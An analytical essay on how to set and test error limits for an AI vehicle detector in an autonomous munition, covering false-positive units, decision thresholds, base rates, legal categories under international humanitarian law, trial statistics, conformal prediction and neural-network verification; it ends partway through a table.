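The 2% error rate in this example is per vehicle because a per-frame rate alone isn't enough to calculate the chance that the detector wrongly marks a vehicle at least once. A camera that records 25 frames a second takes 250 pictures of a van that stays in view for ten seconds. If the detector wrongly marked 2% of frames, and errors were independent between frames, the chance of at least one wrong mark on the van would be 1 − 0.98^250, or more than 99%. Successive frames look alike, so errors tend to cluster and the true chance would be lower.

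Even with an error rate per vehicle, a commander does not know how often a flight will produce a wrong mark. At 2% per vehicle, the detector makes one wrong mark on average over the road with fifty civilian vehicles, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, if the errors are independent. The engagement is the unit closest to the legal question, but engagements are few and their results depend on traffic as well as the detector. Test engineers can reasonably measure errors per vehicle, as long as operational planners convert them into errors per flight. If a developer reports "2%" without a unit, the buyer may think the detector is far better than it is.

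### The limits and the threshold

A table in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) shows why each kind of error needs its own limit. It covers the case where a human operator and a machine each judge whether an object is protected, and either can stop the attack. A protected object is struck only if both get it wrong. If either mistakes a lawful target for a protected object, the attack does not happen and the military objective goes unmet. A single accuracy figure does not separate these errors. If one vehicle in 50 is military, a detector that never marks any vehicle as military is 98% accurate, even though it misses every military vehicle.

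The official who will answer for the weapon's use should set the limits, with legal advice. Wolf reads the duty to take feasible precautions as a comparison between the civilians a measure would spare and the military disadvantage it would cause, such as delay or missed targets. He compares a system in which 20% of proposed targets are wrong with one in which 1% are. Halving the errors would prevent 100 wrong proposals per thousand in the first system and five in the second, so an improvement with a large military disadvantage might be obligatory only for the first. The law allows commanders to consider this disadvantage, and Wolf's method at least requires them to state it, though one could object that five families matter as much under either system.

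Engineers should set the decision threshold last, so that the detector meets the limits. There is a simple rule if the scores are reliable probabilities. Let a wrong mark cost *C*_f and a miss cost *C*_m. Marking an object with score *s* has an expected cost of (1 − *s*)*C*_f, and leaving it unmarked has an expected cost of *sC*_m. Marking is better only when

*s* > *C*_f / (*C*_f + *C*_m)

An official who thinks a wrong mark is 19 times as bad as a miss should ask for a threshold of 0.95. A developer who leaves the threshold at 0.5 is treating the two errors as equally bad, perhaps without noticing.

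The requirement should also specify who may change the threshold later. Wolf uses the example of Lavender, which, according to press reports whose accuracy is disputed, gave most residents of Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 and proposed those above a set threshold as targets. Anyone who can lower such a threshold during a campaign can produce more targets, and more mistakes, without changing the software.

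### How the mix of vehicles changes the meaning of a mark

Wolf's "two out of ten" is a share of the objects the system proposed, while the munition's 2% is a share of the civilian vehicles that came into view. Writers often call both a false positive rate, and confusing them can be dangerous.

Precision is the share of marked objects that really are targets. If *p* is the proportion of vehicles that are military, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then

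precision = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Where half the vehicles are military, this gives 0.475/(0.475 + 0.010), or about 98%. Where one in 50 is military, it gives 0.019/(0.019 + 0.0196), or about 49%, so a mark from the same detector is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 vehicles, both at this threshold and at a lower one where the detector catches 98% of armoured vehicles but wrongly marks 6% of civilian ones.

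| Share of vehicles that are military | Detection rate / false-positive rate | Armoured vehicles marked | Civilian vehicles marked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 95% / 2% | 475 | 10 | 98% |
| One in 50 | 95% / 2% | 19 | about 20 | 49% |
| One in 50 | 98% / 6% | about 20 | about 59 | 25% |

To keep 98% precision where one vehicle in 50 is military, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.04%, roughly a fiftieth of its current rate. Few developers could promise that, so it is easier to restrict where the munition flies. If the official wants at least 90% precision, then by the formula at least 16% or so of the vehicles where it flies must be military. The commander can compare that figure with her intelligence reports, although an estimate of enemy numbers may be much less certain than the detector's error rates.

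The meaning of a score also depends on the share of local vehicles that are military. Suppose a score of 0.88 corresponds to an 88% chance of an armoured vehicle, or odds of about 7.3 to 1, where half the vehicles are military. Where one in 50 is military, and the vehicles otherwise look the same, the odds fall by a factor of 49 to about 0.15 to 1, so the same score corresponds to a 13% chance. An analyst who sees "0.88" on the screen could not know this unless the software corrected for the local traffic.

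Precision is not enough by itself either. In the table, precision halves between the first two rows, but the number of civilian vehicles marked only doubles, from 10 to about 20. Most of the fall in precision comes from the shortage of tanks. A force with excellent precision could also strike many civilians by attacking often. A sensible requirement would limit both the expected share of wrong marks and the expected number per flight, and it would state the traffic for which each limit holds. The detector's error rates alone cannot settle whether its use is acceptable, because both quantities also depend on the traffic.

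### Categories that resist specification

Tanks are a fairly easy target class because they are military by nature. Lawyers can settle the class once, and people who label photographs will mostly agree on what belongs in it. Other legal categories depend on facts that a photograph may not show.

Houses, bridges and buses can be military solely because of how they are used. A bus that soldiers borrow looks the same as it did the day before, so labelling it "military" would teach the detector to mark buses as military. A model might learn to detect soldiers boarding, but they may have got off before the munition arrives.

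Surrender depends on whether someone has clearly expressed an intention to give up. Developers could measure how often a model recognises pictures of raised hands and white flags, but this would not give an error rate for surrender, because people improvise and the meaning of what they do depends on the situation. Wounded fighters are protected if they can no longer defend themselves and do not go on fighting, but a camera may be unable to tell a badly wounded man from one who is taking cover. Both rules matter even when the target is a tank, because the detector could correctly mark the tank while its crew climbed out with their hands up.

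Direct participation in hostilities is even harder to turn into a testable requirement. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting, but lawyers disagree about what counts as direct participation. Dustin Lewis noted in a 2019 post on the ICRC's blog that the US Department of Defense does not accept every aspect of the protocol's wording as customary law. Two competent lawyers might therefore label the same video of a man carrying a crate differently. A better photograph could settle whether a blurred shape is a tank, but a better video would not necessarily settle the lawyers' disagreement, so testers would have no agreed answer against which to count errors.

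Developers of software that ranks people tend to combine weak proxies. In Wolf's invented example, a person with nine incriminating features has a 90% chance of being a target if a tenth feature, which suggests otherwise, is absent, and a 0.1% chance if it is present. Such correlations depend on local habits. Just Security observes that regularly changing one's phone number has reportedly counted, with other indicators, towards coding someone in Gaza as a combatant. But people may change phones because the network has failed or they have fled their homes, and war makes both more common. Just Security compares the phone indicator to a rule that treats any aircraft flying above 300 knots as a threat, although airliners often fly faster. Lewis also asks reviewers to check that software does not in effect assume that everyone may be attacked, which would reverse the presumption that people are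 civilians.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) replies that critics misunderstand the rule on distinction, define autonomous weapons too broadly and overlook how armed forces are actually developing and using them. This reply has some force for the munition, because a tank detector does not need to recognise every kind of civilian in every kind of war. It is much weaker for software that ranks people. In *Target profiles* (2020), the organisation Article 36 proposes prohibiting systems that target people and systems that can change the conditions under which they apply force. A state that rejects that ban can still specify in the requirement that the component does not identify surrender, wounds, participation in hostilities or the use of an object. Planners would then know that these matters must be handled by a person or by restricting where the weapon flies.

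### Whether a risk threshold can be a number

Some writers would go further and fix the acceptable risk in advance. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, adapt a method from climate research. An assessor considers the hazard (such as the warhead and the detector's errors), who is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and which responses, such as geofencing, would reduce the harm. The assessor then places the result in a grid of five severity levels and five likelihood bands, where each cell has a risk rating of negligible, low, high or extreme.

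The munition had a 64% chance of making a wrong mark over the road with fifty civilian vehicles. If each wrong mark led to a strike and the assessor called that harm "serious", the grid would rate the risk extreme. But the grid's lowest band runs from 0 to 20%, so it would rate a one-in-six chance of the same harm negligible. The rating also depends on whether the chance is measured per flight or over several flights. A 10% chance per flight becomes an 88% chance over twenty independent flights, so the same weapon could be rated negligible or extreme.

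Blanchard and colleagues offer the grid as a starting point and do not set final numbers, because there is no consensus on how much risk is acceptable. Their more useful suggestion is to record how strong the evidence is. They would let a low probability based on weak knowledge count the same as a higher one based on strong knowledge. A 2% rate from trials over the intended terrain would then deserve more trust than a 1% rate from a simulator.

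They also propose a formula for weighing the harm to a legal principle against the benefit of using the weapon. It multiplies the degree of interference with the principle by the principle's abstract weight, then divides by the same product for the competing interest. A high result favours protecting the principle. The formula makes a decision easier to inspect, but officials still have to invent every number in it.

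The main objection is that proportionality depends partly on the military advantage of a particular attack, which an error rate measured beforehand cannot include. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that protection will gradually weaken as states "treat probabilistic outputs as substitutes for legal assessment". Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, likewise reject one fixed level of certainty for attacking a target, which they say does not reflect how targeting works in practice.

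The non-combatant casualty cut-off values used by the United States are a precedent for this worry. They set the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed higher approval for a strike, and were never meant as a limit on how many deaths were lawful. *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, argues that decision-support software could worsen the risks of such numbers and entrench an illusion of precision. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests the targeting choices of language models, already takes its thresholds for acceptable civilian harm from the US values.

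A limit on errors has a narrower purpose than establishing that an attack is proportionate. It can keep a poor detector out of service and help a commander know what to expect. Wolf treats measuring the error rate as the first precaution, because nobody can judge whether a further safeguard is justified without knowing how many mistakes it would prevent. That seems right, and refusing to set a limit would not avoid the choice of how many errors to accept, since the detector must have some threshold. The limit should be used only to exclude detectors, and an attack must still be lawful even if the detector meets it.

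Hua starts from the legal scholar Alan Schuller's test of whether it is reasonably predictable that a weapon will comply with the law. She thinks a merely adequate standard is too low. Because developers can program many learning systems to maximise a goal, she argues, they should make compliance predictable to an optimal degree. For the munition, someone still has to make the hard decision of how many missed tanks to accept to avoid wrongly marking one civilian car, because a detector can minimise wrong marks by marking nothing.

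### The data behind the requirement

Every condition listed in the envelope needs pictures. Three camera heights, three levels of visibility, four kinds of ground and three times of day make 108 combinations, even without vehicle types or camouflage. Developers will not cover them evenly. The requirement should set a minimum number of pictures for each important combination, because a large collection may show mostly tanks on sunny firing ranges.

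A model can also learn the wrong proxy from gaps in its data. Wolf describes training data in which the targets mostly belong to one ethnic group and the civilians to another. The software may learn to identify targets by ethnicity, and it will then wrongly mark civilians as targets where everyone belongs to the first group. *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (2024), a post on the ICRC's blog, adds that data lacking diversity may lead a system to treat all civilian men as combatants.

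Wrong labels can also distort the measured error rate. A test set might contain 10,000 vehicles labelled civilian, of which 100 are really armoured vehicles that annotators mislabelled. If the detector correctly flags 95 of those 100 as armoured and wrongly flags 198 of the 9,900 real civilian vehicles, the testers will count 293 errors and report a rate of 2.9% when the true rate is 2%. Labelling errors can also make the detector look better than it is. If annotators labelled a certain farm machine as an armoured vehicle in both the training and test data, the detector will have learned their mistake and the test will score it as a success. The best protection is to include some vehicles that people identified on the ground, so that their labels do not depend on the image.

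The test pictures must also be independent of the training pictures, so developers should separate the data by vehicle, place and date. If they instead shuffled all the frames and set some aside for testing, neighbouring frames of the same tank would land in both sets, and the detector could pass by recognising that tank. Developers can still spoil a well-separated test set by checking each new version against it and keeping whichever scores best. A testing authority should therefore hold the final set and let the developer see only the results.

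Testing is harder with combat imagery because an enemy hides its newest vehicles, and the available pictures come only from the days and places in which a drone could fly. Much of the material is secret, so the contractor may train on substitutes such as captured vehicles, museum pieces and computer-generated scenes, and outside experts can seldom check the result. Substitutes are useful for training, but a good score on computer-generated tanks is weak evidence of how the component will perform on real ones. If the testing authority cannot get independent pictures of a condition, it should remove that condition from the envelope. Commanders will object, since the conditions with the fewest pictures may well be the ones in which they most want the weapon.

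## What trials and statistics can show

If the testing authority shows the munition's detector 149 civilian vehicles and it marks none as targets, its false-positive rate could still be above zero, because a detector that errs once in a thousand vehicles would usually pass the same test. A trial with no false positives does give an upper limit on the rate. That limit depends on how many vehicles the testers used and how independent the vehicles were of one another.

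### How many vehicles a trial needs

Let *p* be the true false-positive rate. If each vehicle is an independent trial, an error on one makes an error on another neither more nor less likely, and the chance of no errors in *n* vehicles is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance shrinks as *p* grows. Testers find the value of *p* at which it has fallen to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* the limit is close to 3/*n*.

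| Upper limit on the error rate | Independent trials needed, with no errors |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Showing the false-positive rate of 0.04% needed for 98% precision in mostly civilian traffic would take about 7,500 clean trials.

After a test run with no failures, engineers can state an upper limit on the failure rate with 95% confidence. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain that if the true rate were above the limit, a run of that length would have no failures at most 5% of the time. This differs from a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit, which would also depend on how plausible each rate was before the test.

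A good detector can easily fail a test that allows no errors. A detector with a true error rate of 1%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of making no errors on 149 vehicles. To have a 90% chance, it would need a true error rate of about 0.07%. Testers can reduce this risk by allowing some errors and using more vehicles. If they allow one error, they need 236 vehicles to show that the error rate is below the same 2% limit.

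Testers have to choose the rule for passing a detector before the trial. One error among 149 vehicles raises the upper limit on the detector's error rate from 2% to about 3.1%. If testers then extended the trial to 236 vehicles and accepted the detector as long as it made no more errors, a detector with a true error rate of 2% would pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%, because it would have a second chance to pass.

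The munition's detector has a true error rate of 2% on civilian vehicles, so it only just meets the requirement. If it wrongly marks 60 of 3,000 civilian vehicles in a trial, the measured rate is exactly 2%, but the 95% upper confidence limit is about 2.5%. A larger trial would bring the limit closer to 2%, but the detector would still nearly always fail to demonstrate with 95% confidence that it meets the requirement. The buyer can insist on a better detector, since ten errors in 1,000 vehicles would give a limit of about 1.7%. Or she can accept 2.5% and tell planners to expect up to 1.25 wrong marks, instead of one, over the road with fifty civilian vehicles.

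### Trials that are not independent

Developers often have many pictures of few vehicles. Suppose a trial produces 3,000 frames without a wrong mark, 100 of each of 30 civilian vehicles. Treating the frames as independent gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the rate of wrong marks, which is far too low because frames of the same vehicle look alike.

A within-vehicle correlation, ρ, describes how strongly errors on the same vehicle go together. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the detector always gets either every frame of a vehicle right or every frame wrong. With *m* frames per vehicle, a standard approximation for the equivalent number of independent trials is

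*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, the 3,000 frames are equivalent to 3,000/50.5, or about 59 independent trials, and the limit is near 5%. This is only approximate because the formula comes from the variance of an average. Testers also can't estimate ρ from a run with no errors, so they have to take the 0.5 from other data.

Filming the same vehicles for longer hardly helps. With 200 frames of each, the equivalent number of trials rises from 59.4 to 59.7, while adding another 30 vehicles doubles it. The munition's requirement also counts errors per vehicle, so the trial provides only 30 results. Thirty results without an error give an upper limit of about 9.5% on the error rate.

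Even tests on separate vehicles may not be independent. A developer might film 149 vans of the same model on one sunny afternoon. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe why software failures tend to cluster. Inputs usually change gradually, so a system that meets one input it cannot handle is likely to meet several similar ones. Conditions may also get steadily harder; low sun, for example, could affect every vehicle in a convoy.

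Salako and Zhao found that good results can eventually reduce confidence for an assessor who doubts that test results are independent. Salako and Muhammad (2026) explain why in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*: favourable conditions can persist, so even a system with too high an error rate may have a very long run without failures. If the detector makes no errors on 10,000 cars on the same clear road, the assessor may begin to suspect that the results reflect the road rather than the detector. She would do better to spread the trial over many places, days and types of vehicle.

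### Trials in military programmes

The US armed forces divide testing into stages. Developmental testing checks the design while engineers can still change it. Operational testing checks whether the people who will use the equipment can carry out their missions with it in realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) cover developmental testing. The department's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect in December 2024, gives procedures for operational and live-fire testing.

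Engineers can replay thousands of stored images through the munition's detector during development, but they can afford far fewer flights. Twenty flights without a wrong mark would show, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of any wrong marks in a flight is below about 14%, even if the flights were independent. Flights can reveal faults that stored images can't, such as a tracker that jumps from a tank to a passing lorry. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of a module may not correlate directly with operational performance. It wants programme offices, testers and operators to keep revising the measures together from early in development.

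Government testers may also know less about the detector than the company that built it. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) argues that many test methods from machine-learning research do not suit defence programmes, because different organisations develop and evaluate the systems. For example, a tester without the training images cannot check whether the test vehicles also appeared in them. The Department of Defense web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* says that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components and that suitable tools are still emerging.

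### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

A 2% error rate is easy to test compared with the rates that engineers require of some other systems. Civil airliners, for example, have a target of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that this target is not absurdly strict, because a thousand aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft contains many critical systems.

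Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test for very low failure rates. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission would run for about ten billion hours on average before it failed. Waiting for one failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. One failure is too few for a reliable decision, and in an example where testers wait for three, the test takes 342 years with 10,000 copies.

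Repairing software as it fails does not avoid the problem, because the bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, leaving those that testers seldom encounter. Butler and Finelli examined a program whose chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as its developers removed bugs. Extrapolating the trend, they estimated that the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini report similarly diminishing returns from a real command-and-control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure less than quadrupled.

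Separate teams can also write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If the versions failed independently, three mediocre ones could together form a very reliable system. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, in which versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Testers would therefore have to measure how often the versions fail together, which for a very reliable system takes about as long as testing the whole system.

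Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which update an initial opinion about the failure rate with test results. An observer who begins with no useful opinion and sees 1,000 hours without failure should give even odds that the system will run another 1,000 hours without failing. To give even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to see a billion such hours. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

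Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive few inputs and that testers can run much faster than real time. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the required testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.32 years. The munition's detector partly fits the exception, because a computer can process stored pictures far faster than vehicles come into view. To show a rate below one in a million per vehicle, testers would need about three million clean trials, which would take three and a half days at a tenth of a second each. Collecting three million sufficiently different civilian vehicles, and establishing what each one was, would take far longer.

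### Combining tests with earlier evidence

An assessor usually knows something about a system before the final trial, and Bayesian methods let her use that knowledge. But they normally require a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible error rate. Few people can justify such a detailed prior, and one chosen for mathematical convenience may make the result more optimistic than anyone intended.

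Zhao and colleagues use a method called conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor states only what she can defend, such as 90% confidence that the developer has met a certain goal. The method then finds the prior distribution consistent with that statement that gives the least favourable conclusion. For a trial with no errors, the resulting confidence that the true rate is at most *p* is

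θ(1 − ε)^*n* / [θ(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

Here ε is the developer's goal, which must be below *p*, and θ is the assessor's prior confidence that the developer met it. In the worst case, a detector that met the goal barely met it, and one that missed it has an error rate just above *p*, where a trial is least likely to reveal the failure.

Suppose the munition's developer aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.2%, and the official needs 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 2%. If she was already 90% confident that the developer had met the goal, she would need to see 42 vehicles without a false positive. If she was only 10% confident, she would need 283. The classical method requires 149 regardless of her earlier confidence. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. To show that a car's rate of fatal accidents was no worse than a human driver's, the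 classical method required 275 million miles without a fatality. Their method required 69 million if earlier confidence was strong and 476 million if it was weak.

Most of the saving comes from the 90%, so the official has to ask what justifies that figure. For self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come partly from a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by ordinary methods. A detector by itself has no such subsystem. Another possible source is the developer's record. Under a formula given by Littlewood and Strigini, an assessor who began with no opinion and then saw *n* successes in *n* similar projects should expect the next to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight successful detectors out of eight would justify 90%, provided the ninth was similar. Few developers of military detectors are likely to have such a record, and a new target or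 sensor would weaken the comparison. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining evidence in this way would increase confidence only modestly, and that seems true for the munition too.

Salako and Muhammad extend the method to classifiers that can make two kinds of error, and show that an analysis intended to be cautious can still be too optimistic. In one scenario, the assessor assumes only that the total error rate cannot fall below some tiny value. If she then sees one false positive, her worst-case confidence drops to zero, and no number of later successes restores it. This is because her assumption allows for a good classifier whose errors are nearly all misses, in which case a false positive is strong evidence of a bad classifier. An assessor who knew only that an error had occurred, and not which kind, could regain confidence after more testing.

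If the assessor can also justify a minimum rate for each kind of error, she can recover, but at one point she needs about 1,000 times as many further successes as she would if the analysis ignored the type of error. These are extreme cases with very strict targets. Still, test logs for the munition should record whether each error was a missed tank or a wrongly marked car, because nobody can work that out from the total.

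### Simulation and searches for failures

Simulation is attractive because computer-generated vehicles cost little. According to Zhao and colleagues, the self-driving car company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and over 10 billion in simulation by 2020. But a simulation estimates the detector's error rate on simulated pictures, in the mixture its designers chose. This estimate applies in the field only if the detector reacts to those pictures as it would to real ones and the mixture is realistic.

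To check the first condition, testers can recreate real scenes from a test range in the simulator, with the same vehicles, positions, light and camera settings, and compare the detector's output on the real and simulated images. They should use scenes that the designers did not use to tune the simulator. The detector may respond to textures or sensor noise that people ignore, so it is not enough for the simulated images to look convincing to people.

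Comparisons between simulated and real scenes have the same statistical limits as any other trial. If the detector gives the same answer for both scenes in all 200 pairs, testers can conclude only that its answers would differ on fewer than about 1.5% of such pairs. Testing it on a million simulated vehicles without an error would put its error rate in simulation below 0.0003%, but the possible difference between simulation and reality is thousands of times larger. More simulation therefore can't make up for a shortage of real trials when the claimed error rate is very low.

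Ordinary simulation also wastes effort if errors occur mainly in rare conditions. Importance sampling, a common form of rare-event sampling, shows those conditions more often and then corrects for having done so. Suppose the detector tends to mistake a lorry carrying long pipes for a tank when the sun is low, and such lorries make up one civilian vehicle in 1,000. Testers could include them in half of 2,000 simulated encounters. Each error on a lorry then gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If the detector wrongly marks 400 of the 1,000 lorries, they contribute

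400 × 0.002 / 2,000 = 0.0004

or 0.04 percentage points, to the overall false-positive rate. An ordinary sample of 2,000 encounters would have contained about two of these lorries. The estimate still depends on the figure of one in 1,000. If the true share is one in 100, the contribution is ten times as large, and running more simulations would not reveal the mistake. Salako and Muhammad note that such methods typically need detailed data or validated simulation models.

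A search for failures can show that a detector makes mistakes, but not how often it will make them in use. A program varies the sun's angle, the load on the lorry and the height of the camera, keeping the changes that raise the detector's score, until it finds a wrong mark. If it finds 50 wrong marks in 1,000 attempts, that does not make the false-positive rate 5%, because the program selected conditions that made wrong marks more likely. If it finds none, the 3/*n* rule does not apply either, since the attempts were not a random sample of what the munition will encounter. Littlewood and Strigini similarly consider "stress testing" of software more useful for debugging than for measuring dependability.

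Searches for errors are still useful because a single example, such as a bus that the detector marks as a tank, may help developers decide what to add to the training data or help the official decide which conditions to remove from the operating envelope. But after the developers retrain the detector, testers need new vehicles to measure its error rate.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction guarantees an average error rate for a model's outputs without assuming anything about how the model works. The software gives a set of labels instead of a single one, and the set should contain the right label with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

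Testers first run the finished detector on, say, 99 calibration vehicles, whose true labels they know. For each vehicle they subtract the detector's score for the correct label from 1, so a large value means that the detector did badly. They sort the values and take the 95th smallest as a cut-off. For a new vehicle, the software does the same calculation for each possible label and keeps every label whose value is at or below the cut-off. The result may be "armoured", "civilian", both or neither. With *n* calibration vehicles and a permitted error rate α, the cut-off is the *k*th smallest value, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α) rounded up to a whole number.

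The guarantee requires the calibration vehicles and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to appear in any order. The new vehicle's value is then equally likely to fall at any of the 100 ranks, so it has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. This holds even if the detector is poor, but a poor detector will often return both labels, which is of little use to a commander.

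The 95% is an average over all vehicles, so if tanks are rare, the set could omit the correct label for every tank. Testers can avoid this by calibrating each class separately. For the munition, they could take 49 civilian vehicles and set the decision threshold just above their highest score. A fiftieth civilian vehicle has at most a one-in-50 chance of scoring higher than the other 49, so its chance of being wrongly marked is at most 2%.

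Conformal prediction needs only 49 vehicles, whereas the earlier calculation required 149, because its 2% false-positive rate is an average over all the sets of 49 that testers might have drawn. Testers draw only one set, and the chance that the resulting threshold has a true false-positive rate above 2% can be as high as 0.98^49, or about 37%. With 149 calibration vehicles, that chance falls to 5%, the same risk as in the clean trial. An official approving one detector with one fixed threshold should therefore ask for 149.

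The guarantee covers the false-positive rate, not precision. It also assumes that the calibration and field data are exchangeable. This assumption fails for successive frames of the same van, and when the munition moves to a place where the vehicles, weather or camera differ from those in the calibration set. Calibration on a summer firing range gives no guarantee for a road in winter, however many vehicles the testers use.

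## What mathematical proof can show

Formal verification can support a claim about every input in a defined set, including inputs nobody has tried, whereas a clean trial supports a claim about vehicles that resemble the sample, at a stated level of confidence. An engineer gives the frozen network to a program called a verifier, along with a set of inputs and a property the output should have. The verifier tries to prove that no input in the set breaks the property. It may instead find a counterexample, which is an input that breaks the property, or run out of time.

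For the munition, the set could be every image that differs from one photograph of a delivery van by at most two grey levels per pixel. The property could be that the detector does not mark the van. A proof can cover all of these images, which no trial could do even for a greyscale patch of 100 by 100 pixels.

### Bounds on a small network

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show the method:

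*h*₁ = max(0, 2*x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.5)

score = *h*₁ − *h*₂

Suppose the network marks an object when the score is positive. At the point (0.6, 0.2), *h*₁ is 1 and *h*₂ is 0.3, so the score is 0.7. An engineer wants to know whether the score stays positive if each input changes by up to 0.1.

Interval bounds carry the lowest and highest possible values through each step. Here *x*₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and *x*₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. The lowest value of *h*₁ is therefore 2 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.7 and the highest is 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3. Similarly, *h*₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The score can't fall below 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 or rise above 1.3 − 0.1 = 1.2, which proves it is positive throughout the set.

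If each input can change by up to 0.2, *h*₁ lies between 0.4 and 1.6 and *h*₂ between 0 and 0.7. The computed lower bound on the score is 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3, so the method fails to prove that the score is positive. But the true minimum is 0.1, at (0.4, 0.4). The bound is too low because it combines the smallest *h*₁, which needs *x*₁ = 0.4, with the largest *h*₂, which needs *x*₁ = 0.8. A verifier that uses interval bounds is sound, meaning it never reports a false property as proved, but incomplete, meaning it fails to prove some true ones.

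A verifier can tighten the bounds by dividing the set, a technique called branch and bound. If it halves the range of *x*₁, the score is at least 0.1 in the upper half, but the check still fails in the lower half. After two more rounds of halving whichever part fails, the score is at least 0.05 in every part, which completes the proof.

It can also keep track of the fact that *h*₁ and *h*₂ depend on the same inputs. Over this set, *h*₂ never rises above the straight line 0.875(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.4), so

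score ≥ (2*x*₁ − *x*₂) − 0.875(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.4) = 1.125*x*₁ − 1.875*x*₂ + 0.35

The right-hand side is smallest at (0.4, 0.4), where it equals 0.05. These linear bounds prove the property without any division of the set.

An exact solver splits the problem into cases according to whether each hidden unit is positive or zero. In this set *h*₁ is always positive, which leaves two cases. If *h*₂ is positive, the score is *x*₁ − 2*x*₂ + 0.5 and its minimum is 0.1. If *h*₂ is zero, the score is 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ and its minimum is 0.7. Each case is an easy linear problem, but the number of cases can double with every hidden unit, so a network with 300 hidden units could have 2^300 cases.

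*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that verifying even simple properties of neural networks with ReLU activations is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but no known method always determines quickly whether a counterexample exists, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method is possible. This result concerns the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to verify.

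### The collision-avoidance study

Katz and colleagues tried their solver on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. The advice originally came from a table of more than two gigabytes. Engineers had explored replacing the table with 45 networks that together took up less than three megabytes. Each network had 300 hidden units and five inputs: the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft, and the speeds of both aircraft.

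The solver, Reluplex, starts with a trial solution that may break some of the "max" rules and corrects the violations one at a time. It divides a unit into its two cases only when repeated corrections fail. Often it had to divide only about 10% of the units.

For 42 of the networks, Katz and colleagues proved that the network would never output "no conflict" in specified situations with another aircraft directly ahead. They also used Reluplex to prove, for 41 networks, that the score for "no conflict" stays within a limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Those 41 proofs took about 110 hours of computing, and Reluplex timed out on the other four networks.

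The counterexamples were at least as informative. In 35 networks, "no conflict" could be the worst-rated advice even when the other aircraft was far away. Engineers later judged this acceptable because the networks were strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice. In another case, one network's output differed from the original table, and the developers planned to retrain it. People had to decide that the written property was too strict in the first case and that the network was wrong in the second. They had the table to compare with, whereas the munition's developers have no table that lists the right answer for every image.

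The study also did not determine whether an aircraft that followed the advice would avoid a collision. That depends on how both aircraft move, which the networks do not describe.

### What verifiers can handle now

The best public measure of progress is an annual competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The organisers ran 13 tools on rented computers of equal cost. A tool solves a problem by either proving the property or finding a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track.

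| Networks | Parameters | Property | Time limit per problem | Solved by the winner |
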